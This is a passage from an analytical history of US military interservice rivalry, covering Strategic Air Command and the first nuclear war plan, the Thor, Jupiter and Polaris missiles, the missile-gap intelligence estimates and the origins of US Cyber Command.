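The Act did not specify exactly what each service would do. In March 1948 Forrestal took the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, to Key West, Florida, to settle this. They divided military tasks into primary and collateral functions. A service could request forces for its primary functions, but it could not justify a larger force by citing collateral ones, in which it helped another service. Strategic bombing became a primary function of the Air Force. The Navy could develop weapons it needed for war at sea, but not a strategic air force.

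The agreement lasted a few weeks. One admiral had already written that the Navy was destined to deliver the atomic bomb, and in April the head of the Navy, Admiral Louis Denfeld, asked Forrestal to accept an interpretation that would have let naval aircraft strike any target. Meilinger, whose history the Air Force commissioned, treats this request as an attempt to go back on the deal. But the boundary between the services' targets was unclear, since an enemy airfield near the coast could belong to either.

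Tight budgets made the dispute worse. Truman held defense spending down before the Korean War, and the three services received roughly equal shares, so one could grow only at another's expense. The Air Force wanted more B-36s, huge bombers meant to reach the Soviet Union from North America. The Navy wanted a very large aircraft carrier, the *United States*, whose planes could carry atomic bombs. In April 1949 Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, canceled the carrier days after construction began.

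Naval officers took their case to Congress that October. Admiral Arthur Radford told a House committee that the threat of an "atomic blitz" would neither deter a war nor win one, and other naval witnesses called the bombing of cities immoral. The hearings embarrassed both services, but they revealed how little the Air Force had analyzed the war it proposed to fight. Truman had already asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could reach their targets and what they would achieve. A committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon reported in May 1949 that the planned attack might cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. The dispute supports Huntington's view that quarreling services tell civilians things a united service might conceal.

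The Navy's objections faded as its own atomic forces grew. The Korean War eased budget limits from 1950, engineers built bombs light enough for carrier planes, and by 1953 the Navy had a firm place in the nuclear offensive, much as the interservice school would predict. The Air Force still gained the most. According to Meilinger, it received nearly half the defense budget by the end of the 1950s, and a third of that share, or about a sixth of the whole budget, went to Strategic Air Command (SAC), its long-range bomber force.

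### How Strategic Air Command came to control targeting

The Army Air Forces had created Strategic Air Command (SAC) in March 1946. SAC was both a combatant command, with a wartime mission set by the Joint Chiefs, and part of the Air Force, which supplied all its people and bought its aircraft. It was weak for its first two years. At the end of 1946 it had 148 B-29 bombers, few of them able to carry an atomic bomb. Curtis LeMay took over in the autumn of 1948 and found that most crews missed by a mile or more on a practice raid against Dayton, Ohio.

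LeMay trained the crews hard, and in 1949 the Joint Chiefs exempted SAC's atomic units from the control of regional headquarters. From 1950, Air Force intelligence officers proposed the targets, joint committees reviewed them, and SAC turned the approved list into flight plans. By 1956 SAC had settled its order of attack. Its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) called for destroying the Soviet bloc's air power first, then the resources that supported its war effort. Bombers are easiest to destroy before they take off, so a force with this priority gains a good deal by attacking early.

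Meanwhile commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific acquired nuclear weapons and made their own plans. Officers who compared the plans found as many as four commanders aiming at the same target. The Navy's new Polaris submarines, which would carry nuclear missiles, made coordination more urgent. The Air Force first sought a single command over every service's strategic weapons. Glenn Kent, an Air Force planner, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the service then settled for a single war plan and a joint staff to write it in Omaha, where SAC had its headquarters. The other services objected, but in August 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates approved the arrangement and the Joint Chiefs made SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, director of the new staff.

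The Air Force dominated the nominally joint staff. In November 1960 a naval officer counted 146 members from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marine Corps. His memorandum, *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* (Blackburn, 1960), adds that every division chief came from the Air Force and that SAC's members could reach Power through two chains of command. The official reason for the imbalance was that each service's share of the staff should reflect the forces it contributed. Blackburn also suspected SAC of distorting intelligence to suit its policy, but he offered no proof, and he was writing to recruit the Army as an ally.

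### What the first integrated war plan would have done

The staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62) in a few months, and it took effect on April 15, 1961. The planners began with more than 80,000 possible targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. They cut these to 3,729 installations and grouped neighboring ones under 1,060 aim points. Then they assigned weapons to each aim point until the calculated chance that at least one would arrive reached the level they wanted.

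That last step explains much of the plan's size. Suppose each weapon has a 60 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others. Two weapons give an 84 percent chance that at least one arrives, three give 93.6 percent and four give 97.4 percent. The fourth weapon adds only about four points, but usually two or more of the four will explode. The official minimum for the chance that at least one weapon would arrive was 75 percent. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) reports from declassified histories that the plan averaged 85 percent, and Blackburn put the figure as high as 97 percent for about 200 aim points.

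The planners also required high levels of damage. They counted blast but not fire or radiation, which understated what each weapon would do. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), their standards required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city the size of Nagasaki, which one bomb of about 22 kilotons had devastated in 1945.

The table below compares an attack by the forces that SAC and other commands kept ready at all times with an attack by every available force. The weapon totals come from *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing that the Joint Chiefs gave President Kennedy in September 1961. The figures for cities and deaths come from their June 1961 report, which Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes.

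| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | About 15 minutes | At least 14 hours |
| Bombers and missiles | 1,004 | 2,244 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| Cities on the target list | 199 | 295 |
| Expected Soviet deaths | About 80 million | About 108 million |

The full force would also have killed about 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland. These figures are rough. The same report put Soviet deaths at 54 percent of a population of 217 million, which would be 117 million. Even so, the attack would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs expected a US first strike to severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet forces able to attack the United States.

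### How little a president could choose

The briefing listed 14 options, but they differed in how long the forces had to prepare, not in whom they would attack or why. A president could spare some targets in Eastern Europe. In principle he could also order the forces to avoid cities, but the Joint Chiefs warned that this carried "certain grave risks" because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole." Later bombers depended on earlier ones to destroy air defenses along their routes, and nobody could rework the plan quickly once an attack had begun. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan did not distinguish communist countries at war with the United States from those that were not, so a war that began over Berlin could have killed a hundred million Chinese.

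The Joint Chiefs gave reasons that did not depend on any service's interests. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, and many were so close to cities that the Soviets might not have recognized an attempt to spare civilians. Bombers held in reserve might not have survived. A surprise attack would have wrecked communications, so the response had to be simple. Any planning staff would have faced these difficulties with the weapons of 1961.

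The plan also allowed for a preemptive attack if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming. Burr cites later interviews in which former Soviet officers said they had feared an American first strike and had wanted a preemptive option of their own. Both sides thus faced the danger at the center of Van Evera's first hypothesis. Each had a reason to attack if it believed the other was about to, so a false warning in a crisis could have started a war.

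Critics inside the government wanted a smaller and more flexible plan. Eisenhower, who as president had approved the mix of military and urban targets, reportedly said that the result frightened the devil out of him. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed replacing the opening attack with a small surprise strike on Soviet long-range nuclear forces (summarized in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, 1961). The strike would have killed far fewer people if it worked, but a president might also have found it easier to order, so having more options did not necessarily reduce the risk.

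Power rejected most of the criticism. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs then wrote more detailed instructions, and the plan that took effect in August 1962 offered five main attacks, some of which avoided cities. This gave civilian leaders more options but did not reduce the destruction very much. The plan still required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to Soviet nuclear sites, and Burr notes that the planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

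### Who held the warheads

In the early years, starting in 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the bombs the military planned to drop. Forrestal argued in July 1948 that divided control invited confusion and delay in an attack. Truman refused to give the military custody, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use a bomb. The services' feuding strengthened his case. His budget director, James Webb, called giving atomic bombs to such jealous and insubordinate services a terrible prospect.

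Civilian custody disappeared in stages. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so from 1950 the military could store the rest of the weapon overseas while civilians kept the core. But speed became more important once the Soviet Union had bombs too. In an exercise in May 1953, the forces supporting NATO took more than 39 hours to deliver a simulated atomic strike, and spent most of that time waiting for nuclear material. That year the military held nine of about 1,160 weapons. By 1959 it held 8,337 of about 12,300, or two-thirds. Newer designs with sealed cores had also made it impractical to store the core separately.

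Presidents also gave up some control over the decision to fire. In the late 1950s Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington and they could not wait for orders. This made a strike on the capital less likely to prevent retaliation, but it also meant that a general who mistook a communications failure for the result of an attack might start a nuclear war.

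Electronic locks, which prevent a weapon from working without a code, offered a way to regain some control. They gained support after members of Congress visited NATO bases in 1960 and saw American bombs on allied aircraft with very little protection. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. Many officers resisted them because they feared that the codes would not arrive in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that SAC had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this. The reluctance extended beyond the Air Force, as the Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

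### Strict discipline and hidden accidents

SAC was probably the strictest large organization in the American military. Its crews worked from checklists, faced surprise inspections and could win promotion on the spot for good performance. No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion of an American weapon, and no crew has launched one without authority. Scholars of "high reliability" argue that organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they put safety first, train constantly and build in backups, and SAC's record seems to support their argument.

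The political scientist Scott Sagan tested that view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) against a rival theory that complicated, tightly linked systems will eventually fail in ways their designers did not foresee. He found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder that was probably a bear. The alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The next day SAC launched a long-range missile from California on a scheduled test. It had been putting nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base, and Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack.

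Backups could themselves create danger. SAC kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken connection. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had exploded, it might have destroyed both the radar and the bomber that was there to report why contact had been lost.

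Sagan also argued that SAC learned too little from such events, because officers had careers to protect and commanders could present a near-disaster as proof that the safeguards had worked. The crash of a bomber in North Carolina in January 1961 can support both theories, since one safeguard worked after the others had failed. One of the bomber's hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode before a single switch stopped it.

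Later experience suggests that a specialized force is better at guarding nuclear weapons and following procedures. The Air Force dissolved SAC in 1992. In 2007 airmen unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed that they were missing for about 36 hours. Investigators blamed a loss of attention to nuclear work since SAC's closure, and the Air Force created a new command for that work in 2009. But Sagan's evidence suggests that a specialized force is worse at noticing dangers its procedures do not cover, and at telling outsiders about them.

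### What independence changed

Airmen preferred early, massive attack before the Air Force became independent. In August 1947, a month before separation, SAC's first commander, George Kenney, wrote that the advantage of a surprise attack had become almost decisive. This is evidence against the idea that doctrine turns more offensive once a service becomes independent, but it is weak because the airmen had largely governed themselves since 1942. Nuclear weapons gave any force reason to fear being hit first, and the growing Soviet arsenal would probably have ended civilian custody of them whichever service owned the bombers.

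Independence had a clearer effect on money, because it let the airmen make their own case to Congress. Eisenhower also had other reasons to fund them, since he believed nuclear forces could hold down the cost of defense. The plan's size is better evidence of an organizational effect, because Army and Navy leaders and Eisenhower's science adviser faced the same Soviet threat but judged the planned destruction excessive. The Navy had its own interest in a shorter target list, which would have suited its few submarines. But Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff, later said in an interview that Burr quotes that SAC's desire to destroy targets several times over had built up its prestige and justified a larger budget.

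SAC's control of the planning staff probably mattered more than the Air Force's legal independence. A staff drawn more evenly from the services would still have planned a terrible attack, but it would have had less reason to demand so many weapons. The plan's lack of options was also partly due to the staff's instructions. Once McNamara and the Joint Chiefs ordered the staff to write separate options, it did so in eight months, still under Power and with much the same weapons.

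## The contest over ballistic missiles and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

While Strategic Air Command was taking over nuclear targeting, the three US services were competing to build ballistic missiles, rockets that carry a warhead above the atmosphere and let it fall on a distant target. Their rivalry led the government to pay for two very similar missiles. It also produced Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that made a surprise attack on the United States much less attractive. The services also disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and the Air Force's high estimates helped create national alarm about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

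### Thor and Jupiter

In the early 1950s the services disagreed about what a missile was. The Army claimed every ground-launched missile as an extension of artillery, according to the Air Force historian Jacob Neufeld (1990), while some Air Force officers regarded missiles as another type of aircraft. LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, expected the first missiles to be useful mainly for helping his bombers reach their targets. The Air Force wanted control of long-range missiles before all its leaders were convinced they were valuable.

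In late 1955 the Defense Department decided to develop two missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. Atomic Archive's *PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile* dates the main Thor contract to December 27. The Navy worked with the Army on Jupiter for about a year, then left to build its own missile. In November 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson gave the Air Force sole control of land-based missiles with this range, so the Army could not use the Jupiter missiles it was developing.

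Budget pressure nearly ended the duplication between Thor and Jupiter. In November 1956 the Air Force estimated that its ballistic missiles would need $1.335 billion in fiscal year 1958. In July 1957 Wilson tried to hold all spending on strategic missiles to $1 billion a year. He suspended production plans for Thor and Jupiter and, as Time reported, told a committee of three to merge them into one missile. Two of the three men ran the competing programs. The committee had not agreed on a plan when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Six days later Eisenhower approved rapid development of both missiles, according to the Army history Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System.

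The Defense Department then planned four squadrons of each missile, with factories building six Thors and five Jupiters a month. The Air Force, which was to operate both, protested that this wasted time, money and effort. It asked the department to cancel Jupiter and buy more Thors, but Neufeld writes that the political obstacles were overwhelming.

*The Great Missile Hoax*, a 1957 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine that took the Air Force's side, argued that rival programs make sense only if they differ in schedule, performance or technology. The test is fair despite the magazine's interest in the outcome, and Thor and Jupiter largely failed it.

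Thor and Jupiter differed more in how the two services planned to use them. The Army wanted mobile launchers that could fire and move away, and *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System* argues that they would have been almost impossible to locate. The Air Force preferred fixed sites. British crews operated Thors at four bases in England from June 1959 to August 1963, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor*, and the Air Force placed Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. Both missiles needed liquid oxygen, which crews loaded shortly before launch. They were within reach of Soviet weapons and easy to destroy on the ground, which gave NATO a reason to fire them early in a crisis and the Soviet Union a reason to attack them first. The Air Force's fixed sites probably made the missiles more dangerous in a crisis than the Army's mobile launchers would have.

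### Polaris and the pressure to strike first

The Navy left the Jupiter program because liquid fuel was hazardous aboard ship and engineers thought they could build a smaller missile that burned solid fuel. That missile, Polaris, had a range of more than a thousand miles. The first submarine to carry it went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. The Naval Submarine League counts 41 submarines built for the program.

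A simple example shows why such a force can calm a crisis. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles at fixed sites, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. Each country has a strong reason to attack first, because it would then face retaliation from only 10 missiles, and if it waited it might be left with only 10 itself. Now suppose each puts 50 of its missiles on submarines the other cannot find. The same attack would destroy 45 of the 50 on land and leave 55, so each country has less to gain by attacking first and less to lose by waiting. A president with Polaris missiles at sea could more safely wait to find out whether a warning was false.

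The first Polaris missiles were also too inaccurate to destroy well-protected Soviet missiles, so Soviet leaders had less reason to fear that the United States would use them to disarm the Soviet Union. But the Trident II submarine missile, which the Navy put into service in 1990, can hit such targets. It protects the American ability to retaliate, but it also gives an adversary more reason to worry about an American first strike.

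Coté (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, compares the Navy's Polaris and Trident II missiles to test whether civil-military, intraservice or interservice relations best explain military change. In both periods, US leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, and the Navy's missile offered a safer alternative. Yet only Polaris changed US nuclear doctrine. The Navy developed it in open competition with the Air Force, which then made its own forces harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, the two services were cooperating. The Navy presented the new missile as a complement to the land-based force, and the Air Force did not make that force any harder to destroy. Coté concludes that interservice relations explain the difference better than civil-military or intraservice relations do, and that civilian leaders can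 encourage competition between the services to produce new doctrine.

Two cases cannot rule out other causes, and Coté himself finds the link weaker for Trident II. *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology* (2010) examines how sunk costs and accumulated expertise can keep a weapons program going, which may explain why Trident II changed so little. In the Polaris years, the Air Force also faced pressure from outside the Navy. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, had been warning that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their bases.

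The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the Air Force's response in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The Air Force spread its bombers among more bases and kept some in the air, and Kaplan notes that both measures strengthened its case for more aircraft. It resisted building underground shelters for them, which did not strengthen that case. Competition may have pushed the Air Force toward safer forces, but the service preferred protective measures that also helped it grow.

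Competition worked better here than it had for Thor and Jupiter, probably because the Navy offered a different way to protect missiles instead of another version of the same weapon.

### Counting Soviet missiles

US intelligence agencies combined their views of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates. In the 1950s, government directives largely confined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to economic and scientific matters and left military analysis to the services. The Air Force therefore supplied most of the estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, which its own forces were supposed to match.

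The first false alarm was about bombers. At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, American officers counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The 1956 estimate was that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs. They found aircraft with numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This meant the factory was building bombers in batches of five instead of the ten the Air Force had assumed, so production was about half the official figure.

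Sputnik ended that dispute by turning attention to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1957. In December the CIA (1957) issued a special estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first became operational, and 500 a year or two after that. Kaplan argues that analysts essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

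Soviet tests soon cast doubt on these figures. By the summer of 1958 American radar had detected only six Soviet ICBM launches, and the American company Convair estimated that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. A panel of outside experts and military officers expected the Soviet total to reach 30 to 40 launches by July 1959. When the panel met that August, the total was 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate," and the agencies stopped describing it as a crash program.

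The forecasts remained far too high. In February 1960 the agencies approved NIE 11-8-59, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961. By August the agencies could no longer agree on one projection, so *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the competing figures for mid-1961. The table compares the main projections with the launcher count from later CIA analysis.

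| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Army and Navy | CIA or majority | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | Low end of 140–200 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
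| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1961 or September | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | About 250 | 91 |

Other counts of the Soviet force are just as low. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1963 found that the Soviet Union had built only four launchers for its first ICBM, all at one site. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two missiles deployed by the end of 1960. It adds that the first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and that the United States never trailed in deployed ICBMs during the supposed gap.

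Part of the error came from a circular method. Because they had so little direct evidence, analysts calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases and other forces, then used the answer to help estimate how many it planned to build. The Air Force's intelligence chief went further, insisting that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build whatever that required. An assumption about Soviet aims could therefore add hundreds of missiles to an estimate, even though nobody had seen them.

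### Who gained from the gap

The Air Force benefited most obviously from belief in a missile gap, because a large Soviet missile force justified more American bombers and missiles. Others also had reasons to believe in the gap. Convair made the Atlas ICBM, and Senator Stuart Symington hoped to run for president. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for Convair, told Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. A committee found no support for the claim and suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

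John Kennedy, the Democratic nominee in 1960, used the missile gap against Eisenhower's party. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Kennedy knew about the intelligence, since CIA director Allen Dulles had briefed him that July. But the intelligence agencies were still forecasting a large Soviet force, so he did not have to invent the danger. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

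The Army and the Navy had the opposite interest, because a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget and left more money for them. Their estimates came closest to the truth, but that does not prove they were more objective. Kaplan notes that the head of naval intelligence had also long refused to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Still, the Army's intelligence chief made a good argument in August 1960 when he objected that much of the evidence pointed to few missiles, and that treating it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation."

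Rivalry also brought the disagreement to the attention of senior officials. Competing estimates can correct one another only if the people using them see more than one. If officials had seen only the Air Force's estimates, a larger Soviet force would have looked certain. This is roughly what happened at RAND, which received estimates only from the Air Force after 1958. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, but they did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

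### How much anyone could have known

The best defense of the Air Force is that nobody could rule out a large Soviet force before satellites photographed the country. Soviet officials kept missile programs secret, and foreigners could not travel freely. The U-2 spy plane had covered only part of the likely deployment areas, so analysts could suppose that undetected missiles were in the rest. Eisenhower suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months during the controversy because he feared the diplomatic consequences, and the flights ended for good when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960.

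People with no stake in the Air Force's budget also overestimated the Soviet missile force. In 1958 the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky reviewed an estimate of 10 Soviet ICBMs for 1959 and thought the total would be closer to 100. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* records that Kistiakowsky also accepted the forecast of 500 for 1961 or 1962. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence bureau estimated 75 to 125 Soviet launchers, more than the CIA did.

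Uncertainty explains why everyone was wrong in 1958 better than it explains why the Air Force's estimates stayed above those of the Army and Navy after 1959, a pattern that fits the services' interests. The Air Force's estimates also fell more slowly as evidence accumulated. In early 1960 the Air Force briefed senior officials on its list of suspected launch sites before giving the evidence to the committee responsible for checking it. The committee's chairman, Colonel Earl McFarland, had to request the material in writing from his own service. Analysts then examined about 95 locations and confirmed only the known test range at Tyuratam.

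But Air Force officers also helped to correct the record. McFarland was one, and another led the group that reviewed the suspected sites almost daily that summer. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a National Security Agency analyst, credits the group's members with setting aside their agencies' positions. A service's interest in an estimate therefore does not determine what each of its officers will conclude, especially when they have to share evidence with people from other organizations.

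The decisive evidence came from Corona, a satellite program that the CIA ran with the Air Force. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told both governments that Khrushchev was bluffing. That summer, satellite photographs showed that many suspected sites contained no ICBMs.

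On September 21, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" of their estimate, to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the first ICBMs, which were large and awkward to operate, and to wait for a smaller model. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and about 250 by mid-1963. The majority forecast 75 to 125 by then, which proved correct.

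These estimates only partly explain American missile spending. Before Sputnik, the plan was for about 80 ICBMs. By February 1958, a planning paper, *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), called for 600 by fiscal year 1964, at a cost of about $5.6 billion in the four years through 1961. The gap made such plans easier to justify, but Sputnik alone would probably have produced a large increase. The United States also kept building missiles after corrected estimates eliminated the gap, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, the small solid-fuel missiles that made up most of the planned 600.

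### How an overestimate can enlarge both arsenals

An equation can show how a mistaken estimate might affect both sides. The example is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It adapts a model of arms races that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson developed in the 1930s:

dx/dt = k·b·y − a·x + g

Here x is one side's arms, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The first side overestimates its rival's arms by a factor of b, so b = 1 means an accurate estimate and b = 1.5 means one that is 50 percent too high. The number k measures how strongly the first side reacts to the arms it believes its rival has, a measures how strongly cost slows its build-up, and g is the build-up it would want even without a rival. The rival follows the same equation with x and y exchanged and its own value of b.

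Arsenals stop changing when dx/dt is zero. Let a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10 for both sides. If both estimates are accurate, then x = 0.5y + 10 and y = 0.5x + 10, and each side settles at 20. If only the first side overestimates by half, its equation becomes x = 0.75y + 10, and the two settle at 28 and 24. The second side estimates its rival's arsenal correctly but still adds 4, because the first side has armed more. If both overestimate by half, each settles at 40, twice the level with accurate estimates. If both overestimate by a factor of two, the arsenals grow without limit.

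The missile gap most resembles the middle case, since the United States published much more about its forces than the Soviet Union did. But the model is much too simple to estimate how many weapons the gap produced. It assumes that b stays constant, but the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was 50 times too high, and the Air Force's error then shrank quickly. It also assumes that governments respond to a frightening estimate only by arming, but Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because he knew how the bomber gap had ended, and invested in better intelligence. The Soviet Union had begun work on its second generation of ICBMs by about 1958, so the later growth of its ICBM force was not simply a response to the American build-up.

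The model also counts weapons without accounting for how easily an enemy could destroy them. Polaris added hundreds of missiles to the American total, which in the model makes the race worse, even though those missiles gave both sides less reason to strike first.

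## US Cyber Command and the proposed Cyber Force

Every US service runs computer networks, so none had as clear a claim to cyber operations as the Air Force had to long-range bombers. The Defense Department gave the mission to a joint command, US Cyber Command, which began work in 2010 and became a full combatant command in 2018. It directs operations, but the services still recruit and promote the people who carry them out. In 2018, Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of continuous activity inside foreign networks. No known cyber operation has started a war, although much of the evidence on escalation predates that doctrine or comes from simulations. Some members of Congress want a separate Cyber Force, but a Senate committee rejected the proposal by one vote in June 2026.

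### From task forces to a combatant command

In the 2000s, one organization under US Strategic Command, the joint headquarters for nuclear forces, defended military networks while another attacked foreign ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), the Air Force declared cyberspace one of its own domains in 2005 and began planning a cyber command. The interservice school would expect a service to try to claim a mission that had no settled owner.

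In 2008 malware from a flash drive spread through American military networks, including classified ones. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn called it in 2010 the most significant breach of US military computers ever. On June 23, 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the two organizations to merge into Cyber Command, a sub-unified command under Strategic Command. Congress authorized its promotion to a full combatant command in 2016. The change took effect in May 2018, and its commander then answered directly to the defense secretary.

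The command grew out of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA lent the command people, equipment and money, and one officer has always led both organizations, an arrangement known as the dual hat. Spying on a foreign network and disabling it require much the same skills, and often the same hidden access. But an attack usually reveals that access, so the spies lose it. A single leader can quickly decide whether to attack or keep spying, though perhaps too often in favor of spying. Ash Carter, defense secretary from 2015 to 2017, wrote that he was "largely disappointed" in Cyber Command's work against the Islamic State, and complained that intelligence agencies tended to delay or block its useful operations.

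Cyber Command's main operating units form the Cyber Mission Force. The Defense Department began building it in 2012, and by 2018 it had 133 teams and about 6,200 people. Some teams defend military networks, some pursue foreign hackers, and others support regional commanders. Each service supplies its own teams through its own cyber headquarters. This arrangement follows the usual American division of labor between services and combatant commands, and it lets the services keep specialists who understand their ships, aircraft and ground units. But it also makes Cyber Command depend on four personnel systems it does not run.

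### From case-by-case approval to "defend forward"

For most of its first decade, Cyber Command needed permission from outside the military for almost any significant attack. A 2012 order by President Obama, Presidential Policy Directive 20, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have serious consequences, such as deaths, major damage or retaliation against the United States. Officials from several agencies reviewed proposals first, and an objection from any of them could cause a long delay.

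In August 2018, President Trump replaced Obama's order with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Its text is classified, but officials have said that it allows the president to delegate authority over a defined set of operations to the defense secretary, who can pass it to Cyber Command. The command can then act within those limits without a new White House decision each time. That month Congress also passed a law that classed secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which exempted them from the approval rules for covert action. The law also allowed the military to respond in foreign networks to sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

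The Defense Department's new cyber strategy followed in September and introduced "defend forward," a policy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, even when that activity falls well short of an armed attack. Cyber Command does this through what it calls "persistent engagement," operating against adversaries continuously instead of waiting for a major attack. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, the command cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political disinformation, according to the Washington Post. It has also sent dozens of "hunt forward" teams abroad at the invitation of other governments. These teams search the host's networks for foreign intruders and often publish the malicious code they find, so that companies can block it and the intruders have to build new tools.

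Cyber Command published its plan for persistent engagement in the spring of 2018, shortly before its promotion, which makes it harder to argue that its doctrine became more aggressive because the organization had gained standing. Russia's interference in the 2016 election had alarmed Congress, and a new president wanted fewer restrictions. The civilian response to a threat therefore explains the change at least as well, as Posen would predict. The delegation of authority probably also mattered more than the command's rank, since a four-star headquarters that needed White House approval for each operation could not have operated continuously. Still, the doctrine suited the organization, because continuous operations require more teams and lasting legal authority. The political scientist Richard Harknett, who helped develop the theory behind them, had also worked at Cyber Command as a visiting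 scholar.

### Why deterrence seemed inadequate

Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, set out part of that theory in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Nuclear deterrence works by threatening a punishment so severe that the enemy doesn't attack. They argue that cyberspace is different because networks connect states constantly and always contain exploitable weaknesses. A rival can steal designs, probe power companies and spread propaganda in thousands of small operations, none serious enough to start a war over, and the gains add up. A state that waits for an attack serious enough to punish will keep losing ground, so it has to keep finding weaknesses before its rivals do.

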